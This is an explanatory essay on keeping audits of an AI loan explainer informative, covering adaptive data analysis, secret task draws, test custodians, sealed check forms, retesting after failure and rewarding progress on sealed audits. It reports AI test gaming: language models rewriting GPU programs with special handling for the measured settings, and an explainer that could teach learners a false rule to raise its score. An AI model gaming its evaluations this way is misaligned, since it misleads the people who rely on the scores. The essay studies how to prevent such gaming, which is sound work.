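However, the formal guarantee requires far more items than a comprehension test can have. To keep errors within 10 points for a dozen versions, with three corrections and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 3.2 million items. Writing new questions for every version would take about 310 items each, or 3,700 in total. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) found more generally that guarantees for noisy answers beat using fresh data each time only when the data set and the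 number of rounds are both large. The paper's alternative, Guess and Check, lets the analyst guess a score and its margin of error, then checks the guess against hidden data. Each failed check widens the margins on later guesses. Guess and Check did much better than the worst-case guarantees, but fresh questions seem simplest for auditing an explainer a dozen times. Since no learner could answer all 310 questions for a version, 400 learners could each answer a different set of 30.

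Simple restrictions on what developers are told can work well in practice, even against a determined attacker. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, let an attacker query a 200-item test 8,000 times. When the attacker saw exact scores, score inflation exceeded their limit in all 20 runs. It never exceeded the limit when they used the Ladder, rounded the scores, scored a fresh subset of items each time or released only one result.

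All of these methods address the chance effects of which questions are on a test form, but not flaws that the test can't detect. If an explainer teaches learners a trick for eliminating wrong options, Thresholdout won't reveal the problem.

### Drawing questions at random

Auditors can also draw each audit's questions at random from a large bank. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference. An evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks. A developer sees both and builds a model, then the evaluator draws the tasks and posts the score. The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, including those the evaluator hasn't thought of.

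If the evaluator uses the same published tasks every time, the developer gains nothing by working on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list of tasks, the top-scoring model could do badly on an important task outside the list. If the evaluator instead draws one task from a secret list, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might be on it. Developers who suspect the loan audit covers early repayment then have a reason to teach it, even if nobody has written a question about it.

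If developers see the tasks after each round, they gradually learn what the evaluator tends to ask. Let k be the number of tasks revealed per round, t the number of rounds and |F| the number of tasks that exist. Let B be the largest difference that the choice of model can make to performance on any single task. Then the loss to society after t rounds is at most

4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

The fraction follows from how the developer learns. The developer starts with a count of one for every task and adds one to a task's count each time it appears. After kt appearances, a share kt/(kt + |F|) of the developer's expectations comes from past tests, and the remainder comes from the original view of what matters.

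Suppose there are 2,000 tasks. The table gives the limit as a percentage of B.

| Rounds | 20 tasks revealed per round | 5 tasks revealed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 12 | 43% | 12% |
| 33 | 99% | 30% |
| 100 | 200% | 80% |

The loss can't exceed B, so a limit above 100% is useless. This means the limit helps only while kt is below a third of |F|, or about 33 rounds at 20 tasks per round. However, tightening one step of the proof gives 2B instead of 4B, which would extend this to almost 100 rounds.

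The limit depends on strong assumptions. The developer has to know every task, start with a correct view of how much each one matters, update by Bayes' rule and then build the best possible model for those beliefs. The formula also fits the starting view only if all tasks matter equally. Real developers may start with a much narrower idea of the test, in which case the limit doesn't apply.

Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with questions from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test for language models. They used the answers of 48 AI systems to estimate how much each question depends on eight underlying skills. Their simulated evaluator knew only the 90 questions, out of a pool of 400, that used four of the skills. In a single round, a developer who knew about all eight skills and sampled enough questions came close to the best result for society, but a developer who trained on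 a published test did not, however many questions the evaluator published.

They then ran the game for 200 rounds. With an unchanging mix of questions, the loss kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more questions per round. But the loss stayed at or below about 0.006 on a performance scale from 0 to 1, so the formula greatly overstates the damage in this case.

The remedy is to keep adding new kinds of task. In each round, the evaluator looks for a gap, for instance in users' complaints, and shifts part of the test towards it. If each round replaces 10% of the mix, the original mix makes up 28% of the test after 12 rounds (0.9¹²). When tasks were added this way in the simulation, the loss rose to a peak and then fell. Adding new kinds of task can also remove blind spots, but it is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of tests for language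 models, gained only about 20 new tests in five years.

### Who holds the test

A custodian outside the company can stop developers from seeing the questions. This is difficult when the model itself takes the test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that running a private test through a company's own interface shows the company every question, and that evaluators have relied on contracts and promises not to keep logs. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to a model.

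An explainer's audit is easier to protect, because the questions go to the learners rather than the explainer. The custodian can give the test on a separate website after the lesson, so the company's servers never receive it. The pre-test is the weak point, because a learner who has just failed a question about compound interest may well ask the explainer about it. The pre-test and post-test should therefore not share questions.

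Published reports can also leak information about a test. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle competition on predicting earthquakes in which a research paper had included a graph and summary statistics of the test data. A few teams found the paper and used it.

The safest questions are those written after the explainer is frozen. In the Konwinski Prize, a competition for AI systems that fix software, the organisers froze the entries for three months and tested them on problems that programmers had reported during that time. A custodian could freeze the loan explainer and then write questions about loans that lenders advertised afterwards.

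The custodian should also keep a log of every look at the results. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate computer screens, offers a good model. Its organisers tie each private run to fixed versions of the data, code, prompt and judge, and release only overall scores. They refuse to run the test if a company can't promise to delete the material or restrict its use. For an explainer, the log should also record who saw the result and what they did next, so that an outsider could count the failures before a pass. Without such a log, keeping the test secret does little to stop selective reporting because, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) observes, developers can still try many versions privately against a closed test and publish only the good results.

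### Checking the audit with a sealed form

A log records how often a team has used an audit, but not how much less informative the audit has become. To measure that, the custodian needs another form of the test, which stays sealed except for rare checks. The self-monitoring assessments that Koretz and Béguin proposed for schools build a similar check into the main test.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows how useful such a check can be. Three leading language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips, and an automatic process kept each rewrite that ran faster on a few measured settings. Gallego then tested the final programs once on a setting that was not used in the selection. Of 53 programs that had become faster on the measured settings, 16 showed no real improvement on the new one. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, but 9 of the 16 had special handling for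 the measured settings, and two gave wrong results elsewhere. Two others had improved legitimately but had no room to run faster on the new setting.

For three tasks, the instructions had accidentally mentioned the held-out setting. Four programs contained code written specifically for it, and they passed. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the runs, this code disappeared. A sealed form is similarly useless if developers know it asks about, say, flat-rate loans, because they can add a paragraph on flat-rate loans. Gallego concludes that held-out checks stay valid only if nobody can list the possibilities in advance. It is easy to list ten topics but hard to list the loans that learners might bring from their own lives.

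A custodian can keep a frozen copy of an explainer's first version and give any new test form to people who learn from it, whereas schools could not give a new test to the pupils of 1986. Suppose the custodian randomly assigns 1,600 adults to the first or the latest version and to the audit form or the sealed form, with 400 in each group. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two forms' gains from the first version to the latest has a standard error of 2 points. A reasonable rule would be to retire the audit form if its gain exceeds the sealed form's by more than 4 points. If the loan explainer gained 14 points on the audit form and 8 on the sealed one, the difference would be 6 points and the custodian would retire the audit form.

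A form can do harm before the evidence against it is that clear, so the custodian should also retire it after a fixed number of looks or any known leak. The sealed form should include a different format and some different topics, because a close copy of the audit form would miss the same problems. The sealed form no longer counts as sealed once developers have acted on its results.

### What to do after a failure

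Developers whose explainer fails its audit can discard that version and start from a different idea. They can also read the test form it failed to find out what went wrong, then retire that form and test the next version on a new one. Or they can patch the explainer and try the same form again, which takes the least effort and is probably the most tempting option.

These choices affect how likely a version that later passes is to be good. In the Bayes calculation for discarding failures, 10% of versions were good, and the audit passed 90% of good versions and 10% of bad ones. Suppose that learning what went wrong doubles the share of good versions to 20%, but that retesting on a familiar test form lets 40% of bad versions pass.

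| Response to a failure | New versions that are good | Bad versions that pass | Chance that a passing version is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the version | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Diagnose the fault, then retire the form | 20% | 10% | 69% |
| Patch and retest on the same form | 20% | 40% | 36% |

In this example, patching produces twice as many good explainers as discarding does, but a pass is weaker evidence that an explainer is good. The result depends on the invented figure of 40% for the share of bad versions that pass the retest, and few teams could tell what their own figure is. If it were only 20%, a passing version would have a 53% chance of being good.

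Showing developers a failed form for diagnosis also risks revealing that every question follows the same pattern, and a new form with that pattern won't help once they know it. The custodian should let them see a failed form only when the replacement's questions differ in more than their numbers.

An explainer that fails an audit can pass a retest without having improved. If its true lead over the leaflet is 2 points below the pass mark, it has a 16% chance of passing an audit with 2 points of noise. Over three attempts with new learners, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. A team that believes a failure was bad luck should therefore run one larger audit, with the size fixed beforehand, and count all the results together.

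### The case against secrecy

An audit may seem pointless if developers can't learn from it. *LLM Olympiad* notes that closed tests make it harder to interpret why a score changed or what it teaches the field. For example, a team told only that its explainer failed doesn't know whether learners misunderstood compounding, missed payments or the wording of a question. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key.

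Developers can still learn from other tests. They can use development versions of the test as often as they like, read every answer and interview the learners, as long as nobody treats those scores as proof that the explainer works. The audit is then needed only to check whether the improvement is real.

Test questions also need not stay secret forever. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes a "sealed exam", in which an independent party tests frozen systems on hidden tasks and then publishes the tasks and the scoring code. A custodian could do the same with retired test forms, so that anyone could check the questions and the next team could practise on them. Some organisers publish half of a test from the start and keep the other half private.

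This doesn't fully answer the objection. If an explainer does well on every development form but fails the audit, the developers know only that their own tests miss something. Showing the developers an audit form and then retiring it makes the most sense in that case.

### Learners, weeks and discarded versions

Testing a dozen versions of the loan explainer might require 4,800 learners for the audits, 1,200 for trials on development forms and 1,600 for one check with the sealed form, or 7,600 in all. They would cost about $19,800 at the $2.60 each that Liu and colleagues paid for a short session, or $380,000 at the $50 each that Contractor and Reyes paid people who came back a week later. Using delayed tests only for the sealed check would bring the total to about $96,000.

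Delayed tests also slow development. If every audit includes a test a week later, auditing a dozen versions one after another takes at least twelve weeks, and a team with a launch date will be tempted to start on the next version before the results arrive. Starting early may help keep the audit informative, because changes made before anyone sees a score can't be a response to it.

Training versions that are later discarded adds to the total cost. Limited release requires almost no additional learners, but it slows improvement. Question writing is easy to leave out of the budget. Fresh items for every version would mean writing about 3,700 questions, and the most valuable ones, in unfamiliar formats and on neglected topics, are the hardest to produce in bulk.

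### Rewarding progress on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta argue that a sealed audit can safely serve as a reward under certain conditions, which would make much of this effort unnecessary. In their proposal, a model learns to predict data, and its reward after each round of training is the improvement in its score on a fixed, hidden dataset. The reward is negative if the score gets worse.

These rewards, each the change from the previous score, add up to the last score minus the first. If the loan explainer's scores went from 61% to 64%, 62% and then 75%, the rewards would be +3, −2 and +13, a total of 14 points. A system can't earn more by forgetting things and learning them again. If the reward ignored losses, the total would be 16 points, and a system could raise it forever by repeatedly getting worse and then better.

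On a finite test, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest error the test makes on any version that training could produce. Only the first and last scores matter, so longer training does not raise this limit. Mittal and Gupta machine-checked the core of the proof.

They also show two ways the guarantee fails. When they scored progress on data the system had chosen, the improvement appeared about 40 times as large as on the sealed audit. When they trained a model directly on a small audit set, its score improved by 2.39 on that set but worsened by 1.50 on new data.

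An audit of human understanding could meet some of the conditions. Counting losses is easy, and a custodian could keep the questions and the type of learner fixed. Keeping Δ small is much harder. With 4,096 possible versions and 1,000 items, Δ is 7.7 points, so the reward could overstate the improvement by 15 points, more than the loan explainer's entire gain. Reward training can reach far more versions than that. It would also need many learners. Mittal and Gupta trained for 5,000 steps, and auditing with 400 people after each step would take two million sessions.

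Testing human learners violates the condition that the system can't distort the audit. In Mittal and Gupta's setting, the model makes its own predictions, and the hidden data stay the same whatever it does. An explainer, however, can change the learners whose answers determine its score, so teaching them a false rule that happens to yield right answers would still earn it a reward. Mittal and Gupta also warn that their result does not guarantee that an audit captures everything its users care about.
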